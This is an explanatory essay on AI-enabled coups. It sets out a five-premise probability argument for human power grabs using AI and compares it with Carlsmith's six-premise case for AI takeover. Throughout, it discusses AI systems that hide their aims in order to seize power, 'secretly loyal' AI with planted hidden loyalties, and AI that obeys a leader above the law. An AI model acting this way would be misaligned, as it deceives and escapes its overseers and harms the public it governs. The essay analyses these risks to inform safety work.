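# Premise Decompositions of AI-Enabled Coups and Human Power Grabs

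## What an AI-enabled power grab is, and how risk arguments are split into premises

An AI-enabled power grab is the illegitimate taking of control over a state, or over the whole world, by one person or a small group, mainly using AI that does what they want. The worry starts from the fact that rulers have long needed soldiers to turn out, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do this work instead, so that a handful of people, or even one, could take over an established democracy.

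That argument is newer than the best-known argument about catastrophic risk from AI, which concerns AI takeover. In an AI takeover, AI systems take power for their own ends, against the will of all humans. Writers on both subjects tend to split the scenario into steps and ask how likely each step is. Their answers depend heavily on what counts as a power grab, and the everyday words for it cover several different things.

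### Coups, self-coups and backsliding

Political scientists use "coup" narrowly. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. They based this definition on a comparison of fourteen earlier studies that disagreed with one another. It excludes popular uprisings, rebel offensives and foreign invasions, because these come from outside the state. It also excludes a police mutiny over food rations in Nepal, because nobody challenged the prime minister, and a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister to step down in 2008, because the general broke no law. A coup need not involve deaths, and it succeeds if the plotters hold power for seven days, so the men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and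 Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successes, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne leave conspiracies out, partly because governments have a motive to invent them as an excuse for repression.

Powell and Thyne also removed 52 cases in which leaders seized extra power, because a leader already in office can't unseat the sitting executive. Such an event is usually called a self-coup (in Spanish, *autogolpe*). *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) describes self-coups as rapid moves by sitting leaders to overthrow their own governments and keep or extend power illegitimately. Goldsmith verified 147 of them between 1950 and 2022, but notes that specialists disagree even about where and when self-coups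 have happened. In a failed attempt in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, whose members voted the decree down within hours. According to an article in Asia Times, self-coups have been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the early 1990s, whereas ordinary coups were the leading cause during the Cold War.

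Democratic backsliding is a slower kind of power grab, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on the office. In the extreme case, it ends in what Forethought calls an executive coup. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the line between the two as blurry and political. The dataset *Incumbent takeovers* records 495 episodes of leaders expanding their own power between 1918 and 2019, involving 279 leaders in 132 countries and covering every kind of regime.

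Writers on AI use "coup" more broadly than the coup datasets do, for any seizure of control over a state, whether by force or by an office-holder dismantling the limits on the office. The difference matters most for company executives. Forethought describes two scenarios. In one, the director of a government AI project orders combat robots that are secretly loyal to him to surround the White House. In the other, the government tries to break up a dominant AI company, and its chief executive has a robot workforce build an army of tiny drones to neutralise the country's military and political leaders. The project director counts as a coup plotter in Powell and Thyne's sense because he belongs to the state apparatus. The chief executive falls outside their definition, though his drone attack is clearly no less a coup. Because the standard coup data exclude company leaders, a base rate taken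 from them is very weak evidence about some of the actors who worry Forethought most.

### Extreme power concentration and AI takeover

Extreme power concentration is a condition that a society can reach with or without a coup. 80,000 Hours uses the phrase for a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. No institution does that today, not even the most powerful governments, so a successful power grab in one country would be a step towards extreme power concentration but might still fall far short of it. Hadshar describes two other forces that could concentrate power. One actor might become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it.

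In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define such concentration in three parts. AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They borrow their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Their definition of power concentration has no test of legality, so a firm or government that met all three conditions without breaking a rule would still qualify.

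After a human power grab, AI serves the aims of at least one person, whereas after an AI takeover, no human is in charge. 80,000 Hours cautions that the distinction isn't clean and that many scenarios will involve some of both.

### Three hard cases

An elected president might lawfully replace the civil service with AI. Forethought sketches a case in which a popular president demands that the new systems put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality. Officials resign in protest, and the courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead. This is not a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, because nobody has unseated anyone. It is not obviously a self-coup either, because the courts' permission makes the move hard to call illegitimate, unless the pressure on the judges is enough to invalidate that permission. A distant precedent is Khaled el-Azm, who became premier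 of Syria in 1962 through a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Powell and Thyne judged these moves constitutional and left them out of their data.

Automation of this kind probably falls short of a power grab but supplies the means for one. The power grab happens when the president uses the obedient bureaucracy for something the office doesn't allow, such as ignoring a lost election. By then, the officials who might have refused are gone. This result is awkward because the best time to object is before anyone has done anything that meets the definition.

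A company that grows richer than states without breaking a law is further still from a coup. No company today is close to this. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or roughly 0.6% of world output. 80,000 Hours considers an AI developer with a monopoly that earns trillions of dollars a year and grows faster than everyone else until it holds nearly all the world's resources. That would be difficult, because the company would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. If it succeeded, parliaments might still sit but perhaps be unable to carry out any important decision the company disliked.

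Nobody in this story has seized a state, so there has been no power grab, but all three of Stead and Hobbs's conditions could still hold. Forethought's drone army story begins with the same kind of growth and becomes a coup only when the government tries to enforce its law and the chief executive responds with force. A power grab is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for extreme power concentration, and the probability of one can't be used as the probability of the other.

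A plotter might also use an AI that is secretly misaligned, meaning that it has aims of its own and hides them. Forethought thinks such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves. Obvious misalignment would deter most plotters. The early stage would look like an ordinary human coup, but the outcome should be classed as AI takeover, with the coup as a step towards it, because the AI only appears to do what the plotter wants and ends up in control. Anyone adding the two risks together needs a rule like this to avoid counting the same scenario twice.

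### How a premise decomposition works

A premise decomposition takes a conclusion that is too big to judge in one go and splits it into steps, each with a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have come true. Mathematicians call a probability of this sort conditional, and write it with a vertical bar: P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. The probability that both happen is a product:

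P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A third step C multiplies this by P(C | A and B), and so on down the chain.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a president declares emergency rule, and a 50% chance that the army obeys if that happens. The chance of both is then 5%. The 50% has to apply to cases where the president actually declares emergency rule, rather than to such an order given in an average week, because a president who goes ahead has probably sounded out the generals first.

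The main benefit of splitting a risk argument into premises is that two people who disagree about the conclusion can find the premise they disagree on. However, multiplying a long chain of probabilities introduces errors of its own.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition in this field is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely misaligned, power-seeking AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

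The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, using models of the world that represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve.

| Premise, assuming all those above it | Carlsmith's probability, 2021 | Product so far |
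|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
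| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.

The third and fifth premises lower the overall probability the most. On the third, Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be very difficult to build, but thought that one that merely behaved well in the circumstances it would actually meet might not be that hard, and that ordinary testing would expose many failures before deployment. The fifth premise concerns scale. A trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and people who had just suffered it would have every reason to act. The 95% for the final premise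 has the least support, as Carlsmith admits to not having thought about that premise very much.

Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, dropping the one about incentives. The probability of the alignment premise falls from 40% to 35%, though its wording hardly changes, because the estimate no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. The overall estimate is still about 5%.

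These figures are out of date. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new numbers for the separate premises. The original estimate was also imprecise, since low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations seemed salient. The 65% for the first premise now looks the most dated. By April 2025 Forethought was reporting that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI would plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

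Carlsmith's division of the argument into premises has lasted better than the probabilities he assigned to them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in deployment, which researchers can test.

### What the argument leaves out

In a footnote, Carlsmith sets aside scenarios in which "AI systems empower human actors in the wrong ways". The premises exclude these scenarios too. The third and fourth concern power-seeking that nobody intended, so they don't cover an AI that helps a general seize the capital on the general's orders. The fifth requires that roughly all of humanity lose power, but a dictator with a loyal AI workforce would still hold power.

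On the 2021 numbers, there is a 52% chance that the first two premises hold, and a 60% chance that the third then turns out false. That puts about 31% of the probability in worlds where people can build very powerful AI, have strong reasons to, and don't find safe AI much harder to build than unsafe AI. Carlsmith's calculation rightly excludes these worlds because it concerns misaligned AI. But they are dangerous for a human power grab, since a plotter needs AI that reliably does what its controller wants. Forethought points out that people who can align AI to a goal can align it to one person's goals.

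Better alignment might even remove a deterrent, since 80,000 Hours notes that people who fear their AI could turn on them have a reason not to attempt a power grab. Some of the scenarios that Carlsmith does count also involve human plotters, because the report lists dictators, terrorists, corporations and political parties among the actors that a misaligned AI might empower for its own purposes. The matching five-premise argument about human power grabs replaces the step about alignment with steps about who commands the AI and whether they try to take power with it.

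## Five premises for a human power grab, set beside the case for AI takeover

Most parts of the argument about human power grabs were in print by 2023, but not yet as a series of steps. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the dangers of AI into malicious use, races between developers or states, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. They put concentration of power under malicious use, alongside bioterrorism and disinformation. In their scenario, a government tries to protect people from terrorists with AI by watching its citizens closely and keeping the best systems in the hands of a trusted minority, which could then entrench itself as a totalitarian regime.

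Hendrycks and colleagues had already made much of the later argument in about a page. They argued that with AI, an ever smaller group could watch and control a population without enlisting millions of willing officials. The data centres and computing power that AI runs on are unevenly distributed. Totalitarian regimes have often fallen at weak moments such as the death of a dictator, and AI is hard to destroy. But their account doesn't specify who takes power, and nobody resists. They set out to ask what could go wrong and gave no probabilities.

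They suggest restricting access to dangerous models as one remedy for bioterrorism, but concede that keeping powerful AI in few hands could worsen inequality of power, a problem that persists in the subject. They would like a democratically accountable body to hold such systems, under strong checks and balances. A government that adopted the restrictions without the checks would make a power grab easier.

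### From a warning to an argument

By 2025, lists of AI risks included human takeover as a separate item. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence" among the challenges that would follow if AI began to speed up research, including research on AI itself. The paper argues against the view that everything depends on alignment, according to which people either fail to align AI and permanently lose control, or succeed and have it solve their remaining problems. Human takeover is a problem for this view because someone who has seized power with obedient AI is unlikely to use it to help give that power back. Agreements to share power may be feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

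Forethought's April 2025 report added details that the 2023 account lacked. It identified the people most likely to attempt a coup (leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials) and described how each might gain control of AI, through systems openly or secretly loyal to them or through access that nobody else has. It then traced specific paths from that control to a coup, such as hacking an automated army or secretly building a new one, so critics could identify the step at which a given scenario would fail.

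Hadshar's problem profile, which 80,000 Hours published in the same month and updated that December, is broader because it includes ways for power to concentrate without a coup. In the announcement, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar warned readers not to take it as a consensus view, since people who work on the subject disagree about the basic nature of the problem. Some worry only about one ruler or a handful, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Among those who expect a deliberate seizure of power, some think of a company's chief executive and others of a head of state.

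A deeper disagreement is whether anyone has to seize power at all, since economic forces might empower a few people who weren't aiming for it. Hadshar doesn't know which danger is larger and would like more analysis of how they interact. Hadshar notes that it is hard to end up with a single person in charge without a power grab. But the best time to prevent one might be early, while it still looks like a gradual loss of checks and balances.

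A research map from 2026 starts from these economic forces. It sorts the ways AI could concentrate power using the sociologist Michael Mann's four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. The main driver is automation, which takes away the leverage workers have from being able to refuse. Labour now receives about 55% of GDP. If that share fell, the difference would go to owners of capital, a much smaller group. A runaway lead in AI research would make this worse, but automation would shift power even if rivals were evenly matched.

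On this map, other kinds of power tend to lead to political power, because money, armies and audiences can all be converted into it. The map is based on the assumption that AI more or less reliably does what its operators want, and it includes no forecast. Several branches, including the one about wages, lead to concentrated power without anyone trying to seize it, so an argument about power grabs covers only part of the map.

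### Two questions that three steps leave out

Davidson has compressed the parallel with AI takeover into three steps. Both versions begin with humanity developing superhuman AI. In the takeover version, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and then seizes it for itself. In the coup version, a small group controls the AI, and the AI seizes power for that group.

A human power grab and an AI takeover would probably rely on the same abilities, such as hacking and weapons design. Forethought also sees a close analogy between a secretly loyal AI and a scheming one, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Both deceive their overseers, but someone deliberately builds the deception into a secretly loyal AI. Audits for hidden aims could therefore help against both.

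The middle steps don't match, however. "Misaligned and power-seeking" describes what an AI is trying to do, whereas "controlled by a small group" doesn't specify what the group wants. A company's directors might control enough AI to overthrow a government but use it only to sell software. The parallel would be exact only if the group were power-seeking too, and whether such a group would exist is a separate question. Forethought makes no claim about how many people would try to seize power this way, but considers the threat serious enough to guard against despite that uncertainty.

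The word "seizes" also takes success for granted. Carlsmith warned against this assumption for AI. He called the move from "seeks power" to "gets/keeps power" non-trivial, and gave seeking power and disempowering humanity separate premises. Human attempts to take power can also fail. President Yoon's soldiers went where he sent them, but his martial law still collapsed within hours.

### The five premises

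Restoring these two questions and adding one about what happens after the seizure gives the argument five premises. Each premise assumes that the ones above it hold.

1. Capability: AI becomes able to do the work for which a power grab now needs many people.
2. Control: a small group comes to command such AI, through open loyalty, secret loyalty or exclusive access.
3. Attempt: someone with that command tries to seize power.
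4. Success: the attempt gets past courts, legislatures, armed forces, rival firms, employees and the public.
5. Lasting harm: the seizure endures and is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

This list is a reconstruction, and none of the sources sets out all five premises in this form. Capability and control come from Forethought's analysis of what AI would change. The separation of attempt from success follows Carlsmith, as does the decision to end with a premise about existential catastrophe. Written as a product, the argument is:

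P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(control | capability) × P(attempt | capability and control) × P(success | all of these) × P(lasting harm | all of these)

Multiplying all the factors except the last gives the probability of a successful AI-enabled power grab. That could be much higher than the probability of an existential catastrophe, so a forecaster who gives a single figure for "AI coups" should say which probability it is.

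The scenario in which a project director's combat robots surround the White House illustrates the premises. The project gains the capability when it builds an AI system that can improve itself. The director gains control by replacing human researchers with AI that answers only to him, then having that AI build a secret loyalty to him into every later system, including those the army buys. He makes his attempt when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, and it succeeds because the generals can't override the machines. The scenario ends with the director declaring himself head of state, so it doesn't cover how long or how badly he rules.

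In this story the director gains control first and tries to rule the country later. Forethought finds it more plausible that a plotter starts out wanting a much more moderate amount of power, and thinks many people might try only if an opportunity arose. The order of the premises suits such opportunists. It fits less well when a chief executive plans a coup from the beginning and plants secret loyalties to carry it out, because he begins the attempt before he has control. If he gains control that way, the attempt premise should have a high probability. The probability should be lower for a president who inherits an obedient automated army from a predecessor, so a single probability for the attempt premise has to average over very different people.

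### How they compare with Carlsmith's six

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* has already matched Carlsmith's premises to another list, but both of those lists concerned misaligned AI. The five premises here concern a human power grab, and some of the matches are loose.

| Human power grab | Nearest premise in Carlsmith | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems | Mostly carries over. The AI has to replace people, but on some routes it need not plan or understand politics |
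| Control | 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems; 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Incentives still matter on some routes. Who commands the AI replaces how hard it is to align |
| Attempt | 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways | A person supplies the aim, and the AI's power-seeking is intended |
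| Success | 5. This power-seeking grows until it disempowers roughly all of humanity | One state is enough, but one group has to win |
| Lasting harm | 5. The disempowerment is permanent; 6. It is an existential catastrophe | Permanence becomes an open question, and at least one human keeps power |

The capability premise carries over best between the two arguments, since both require AI that beats the best humans at work that brings power. A human power grab also requires many copies of that AI, because they have to replace so many people. Forethought starts from an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched humans in what it achieved per operation, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies. Forethought leans towards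 the upper end. Even a million copies could staff a large civil service, but they would need robots to patrol the streets.

The human argument also requires less of the AI. Carlsmith's systems have to make plans and understand what gaining power would achieve, because otherwise they wouldn't seek it. In a human power grab, the plotter can do the planning, and drones that follow orders without understanding their purpose could still help overthrow a parliament. Carlsmith would take substantial comfort from a discovery that systems without planning and strategic awareness were just as useful for some of the tasks people want done, but it should be less reassuring to anyone worried about generals and chief executives. Secret loyalty is an exception, because Forethought uses the term for AI that works flexibly for its hidden master, and a system with only a few planted responses to rare inputs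 could not do that.

Incentives to deploy AI are no longer a separate premise, because only some routes to a power grab depend on them. AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to particular people become dangerous when armies and governments deploy AI on a large scale. Exclusive access to AI could be dangerous without such deployment, because a company with a large enough lead could design and build its own weapons while the official army still consisted of people.

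The attempt premise differs most between the two cases in the kind of evidence it needs. Carlsmith expects misaligned AI to seek power because power helps with almost any objective, and researchers can look for this behaviour in AI systems. Power is useful to people for the same reason, yet most never attempt a coup. Estimating who would try depends more on history and psychology than on computer science.

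Human plotters start from a better position than a misaligned AI. The obstacles Carlsmith lists for an AI include acquiring computing power, raising money and hiding its activities. A chief executive already controls the company's data centres and money, and a head of state can classify the whole project. For these people, the remaining obstacles are mostly other people and their AI.

The two arguments also differ in how many winners they allow. In Carlsmith's argument, many AI systems could compete with one another and humanity would still lose, as long as humans were left out. Chimpanzees are in that position today, even though no single human or institution is in charge of the world. A human power grab requires one small group to win control, at least within a country. If several company leaders and a president all wanted to take over the same state, they might block one another, so more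 plotters do not necessarily mean more risk.

Carlsmith's 95% for his final premise can't be reused for the lasting-harm premise, because it assumes his previous premise, that nearly everyone has permanently lost power. A coup doesn't establish that the new ruler will last or that his power will extend beyond the country, so the lasting-harm premise has to cover both questions. Forethought argues that a coup in the country leading in AI could eventually lead to control of the whole world, but the plotter would still have to gain that control after the coup.

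The result also depends on how much harm is required. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a lower threshold than Carlsmith does, counting any development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. A regime that permanently took 1% of all resources could meet that threshold, and so could the risk of a stable world tyranny that a revolution might, with luck, overthrow. Neither clearly meets Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe.

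### Whether the argument depends on alignment

If safe AI turns out to be easy to build, that would seriously weaken Carlsmith's argument but not the argument about human power grabs, and his definition of alignment helps to explain why. Carlsmith calls an AI's behaviour misaligned if its designers didn't intend it and the fault lies in the AI's objectives. He notes that designers may have bad intentions, but leaves that problem aside. In a footnote he imagines Bob, who wants to make as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob. By the same standard, robots designed to overthrow a parliament on their general's orders would be fully aligned if they did so.

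Carlsmith also wrote that he would feel substantially better if people learned to align AI with the intentions of a single designer or group. That is reasonable if the worry is AI takeover, but someone plotting a human power grab needs the same technique.

None of the five premises requires alignment to be easy or hard, but its difficulty affects several of them, possibly in opposite directions. Even if alignment is very hard, a developer might manage it at great expense. If only one did, its leaders would have the only powerful AI that anyone could rely on, which is a form of exclusive access. Easy alignment would give many people dependable AI, including people who might resist a coup.

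Forethought makes the stronger claim that AI-enabled coups are a risk whether or not humans can align AI to a desired goal. All five premises can hold if humans can align AI, but otherwise the claim depends mainly on the possibility that plotters unwittingly use an AI that hides its aims.

This is correct as a claim about coups, since the government can still fall. But the five-premise argument fails in this case because the plotter never commanded the AI, so the control premise is false. A small group can seize and keep power only if alignment works at least well enough for the group's own purposes.

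Carlsmith calls a system practically aligned if it doesn't misbehave on any of the inputs it will actually receive, whatever it might do on others. For a plotter, those inputs include the coup itself. An official can check over several years that an AI handles tax returns properly, but he can't openly rehearse an order to arrest the legislature. A plotter with private access to the system could run simulations, but would have to hope that the AI behaved the same way during the real coup. This probably makes a coup riskier for anyone whose AI is only roughly reliable, though someone desperate or confident enough might accept that risk.

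Successful alignment could also defeat the plotter. Forethought's claim concerns AI that people can align to a goal of their choosing, and they might choose the law or the good of society over the wishes of whoever is in charge. If developers made AI refuse illegal orders so firmly that not even their own executives could change it, the control premise would fail. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law for this reason, but admits it is unclear what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Obeying the law would not be enough on its own, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. Forethought gives the example of planting a secret loyalty in the next generation of AI.

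## Automated enforcement: AI that replaces soldiers and officials

A small group could command powerful AI most directly by having it openly obey them in jobs that soldiers, police officers and officials do now. How much power this would give the group depends on why anyone seizing power needs those people.

### Why a coup needs other people

Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player does best by choosing what the others choose. In the first hours of a coup, an officer can't easily tell who is winning, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*). Officers therefore try to join the side they expect everyone else to join.

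A toy calculation (not Singh's) shows how far this can override an officer's own preferences. Suppose a colonel loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side and gains 2 points from standing by the government. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, he loses an average of 10(1 − p) points by joining it and 10p − 2 by staying loyal. The first loss is smaller when p is above 0.6, so even a colonel who prefers the government will desert it if he thinks the coup is that likely to succeed. His desertion then makes the next colonel more likely to join.

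In Singh's data, coup success correlates strongly with the plotters' ability to appear in control and bound to win, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, the plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, and brute force and popularity matter much less. High-ranking plotters also succeed more often. On this account, soldiers' moral objections are a smaller obstacle than the need to convince them within hours that the coup will succeed.

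Officials usually resist more quietly, by working slowly, leaking or declining to cooperate. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that they can do this because politicians can't fully observe what their staff think or do. Autocrats have the same problem, and they usually respond by appointing people for loyalty. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off between loyalty and competence. The general who wins wars is also the one best placed to start a coup, so dictators tend to promote mediocre people, and their states then make poor decisions and handle crises badly.

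### How obedient AI would remove that need

AI has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader or a few, above the law and other authorities. An army could create such a force by buying drones and robots that can do a soldier's job without a human operator, and setting up its command system to give one person the final say over them. If that person ordered the machines to surround the parliament, they would all obey, and their obedience wouldn't depend on colonels judging which side would win.

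Plotters would not need to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Machines that are certain to obey would also influence the remaining human officers. If the machines' presence raises a colonel's estimate of the plotters' chances from 30% to 70%, he changes sides without anyone having to persuade him.

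One weakness in this argument is that officers might be much readier to fire on robots than on fellow soldiers. Small coups have worked partly because other officers stood aside, and some may have done so to avoid killing other soldiers. Machines with singular loyalty to a president would also help that president carry out a self-coup, but make it harder for a general to overthrow the president.

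AI has advanced much further in police surveillance than in making arrests. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes how the authorities in Xinjiang combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. In July 2026, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee announced that its software could search terabytes of video and had identified hundreds of suspects, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. But people still have to make the arrests, and Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance alone does not amount to enforcement, because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey.

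Robots could close that gap if they became capable and cheap enough. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, a cost that might fall below $1 with mass production. However, robots are still far from matching people at every physical task.

Automated repression also makes mistakes. A system that scores people for disloyalty needs a threshold, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* explains why no setting is safe for the ruler. A low threshold punishes many innocent people and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. If 100 people in a city of a million are plotting, a system that wrongly flags 1% of the others will produce about 10,000 false suspects. Better AI would reduce both kinds of error, but a ruler would still have to trade one against the other.

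The civil service could be automated sooner than the military because its work doesn't require robots. Gunitsky distinguishes between using AI to monitor subordinates and using it to replace them. Monitoring can provoke the people being watched. China's Zero Trust system compared records in over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism, but local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from their own bureaucrats. Replacement avoids this problem. Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors don't exist, and cited as a benefit that the police won't search their homes.

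Cheap AI labour would also let governments use powers they have on paper. Forethought points out that many legal powers go unused for lack of staff, and that a leader with enough AI could enforce neglected laws selectively against opponents. It worries most about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Strikes would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could later replace even the people who helped with the coup.

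### Why AI might obey a leader above the law

Forethought expects pressure for AI to follow the law, established rules and ethical norms, with especially close scrutiny in the army and the government. It therefore doesn't expect singular loyalty by default, but it argues that this pressure could fail.

Even leaders who aren't considering a coup have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI, and the authority to ask for it. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can plausibly insist that military robots obey presidential orders. Company managers might reject ethical limits on an AI engineer because those limits would slow it down, which would leave a system that refuses illegal instructions but carries out legal but unethical ones.

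It is also hard to specify what the AI should do instead. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Officials who fear losing a war also have little patience for slow testing. A pandemic or natural disaster could create similar pressure to rush under emergency powers.

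The strongest of these reasons is probably that the right behaviour is hard to specify, because this is a problem even if nobody has bad intentions. To prevent a coup, a military AI would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves the human operator to judge whether they are legal, and few generals would want to buy a weapon that might refuse their orders. Forethought's reasons make singular loyalty plausible, but they don't show how often it would happen.

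### How far automation had got by late 2026

US military leaders want to automate quickly. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a strategy memo on accelerating "military AI dominance". The memo set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes GenAI.mil, a platform launched the month before to give generative AI to the department's 3 million personnel. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports plans to put the language model Grok on classified networks. This haste fits Forethought's prediction that military competition will drive adoption.

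So far, however, the systems mostly analyse and advise. During the conflict with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools but said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The Chinese military's official newspaper likewise keeps repeating that final authority belongs to the human commander, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the country's top generals. If the investigations reflect distrust, that kind of distrust makes obedient machines attractive.

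Civilian governments have announced more automation than they have shown to be in place. Schneier (2026), writing with Nathan Sanders in *Essays*, counts 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the US federal government, 70% more than in the last list published under President Biden. Gunitsky cites the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, who announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, and a Russian minister who said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. None of these figures shows how many decisions humans no longer make, or whom the AI obeys.

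### The engineers who remain

In *The AI Autocrat*, an October 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that a ruler who automates the state would depend on engineers instead of soldiers and officials. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. They could decide which threats the ruler hears about. During a revolt like Yevgeny Prigozhin's march on Moscow, they might keep the ruler from seeing the threat by letting alerts arrive a few hours late or making a recognition system fail.

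Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' guard. Part of their evidence is the concessions the Kremlin made to IT workers when they began to leave Russia in 2022. It deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes, subsidised their mortgages, and spared them when it mobilised reservists that September. This is good evidence that the regime found technical workers hard to replace, but weaker evidence that a small team could coerce a ruler, since the Kremlin was trying to keep a whole profession in the country.

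Even if the engineers had this power, it might not protect anyone else. The Praetorian Guard auctioned the empire to the highest bidder and did not restore the republic. A few engineers who displaced a dictator would still be a small group in control of a state. They would also be easier to bribe or watch than an officer corps. But each of them would have far more leverage than a soldier, so a single refusal at the right moment could stop a coup.

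The argument also depends on AI needing human maintenance. Gunitsky says AI systems don't run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they soon would. Forethought's scenarios assume AI that can do AI research. AI good enough to replace a colonel could probably also replace the engineer who maintains it, and the engineer's job doesn't require a robot body.

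The reply therefore holds for a transitional period, which could still matter a lot. The ruler would have to trust the engineers while they trained their own replacements, and the engineers could make the new systems secretly loyal to themselves. Afterwards, the ruler would depend on AI whose work was as hard to judge as the engineers' had been. If that AI had aims of its own, the result might be an AI takeover.

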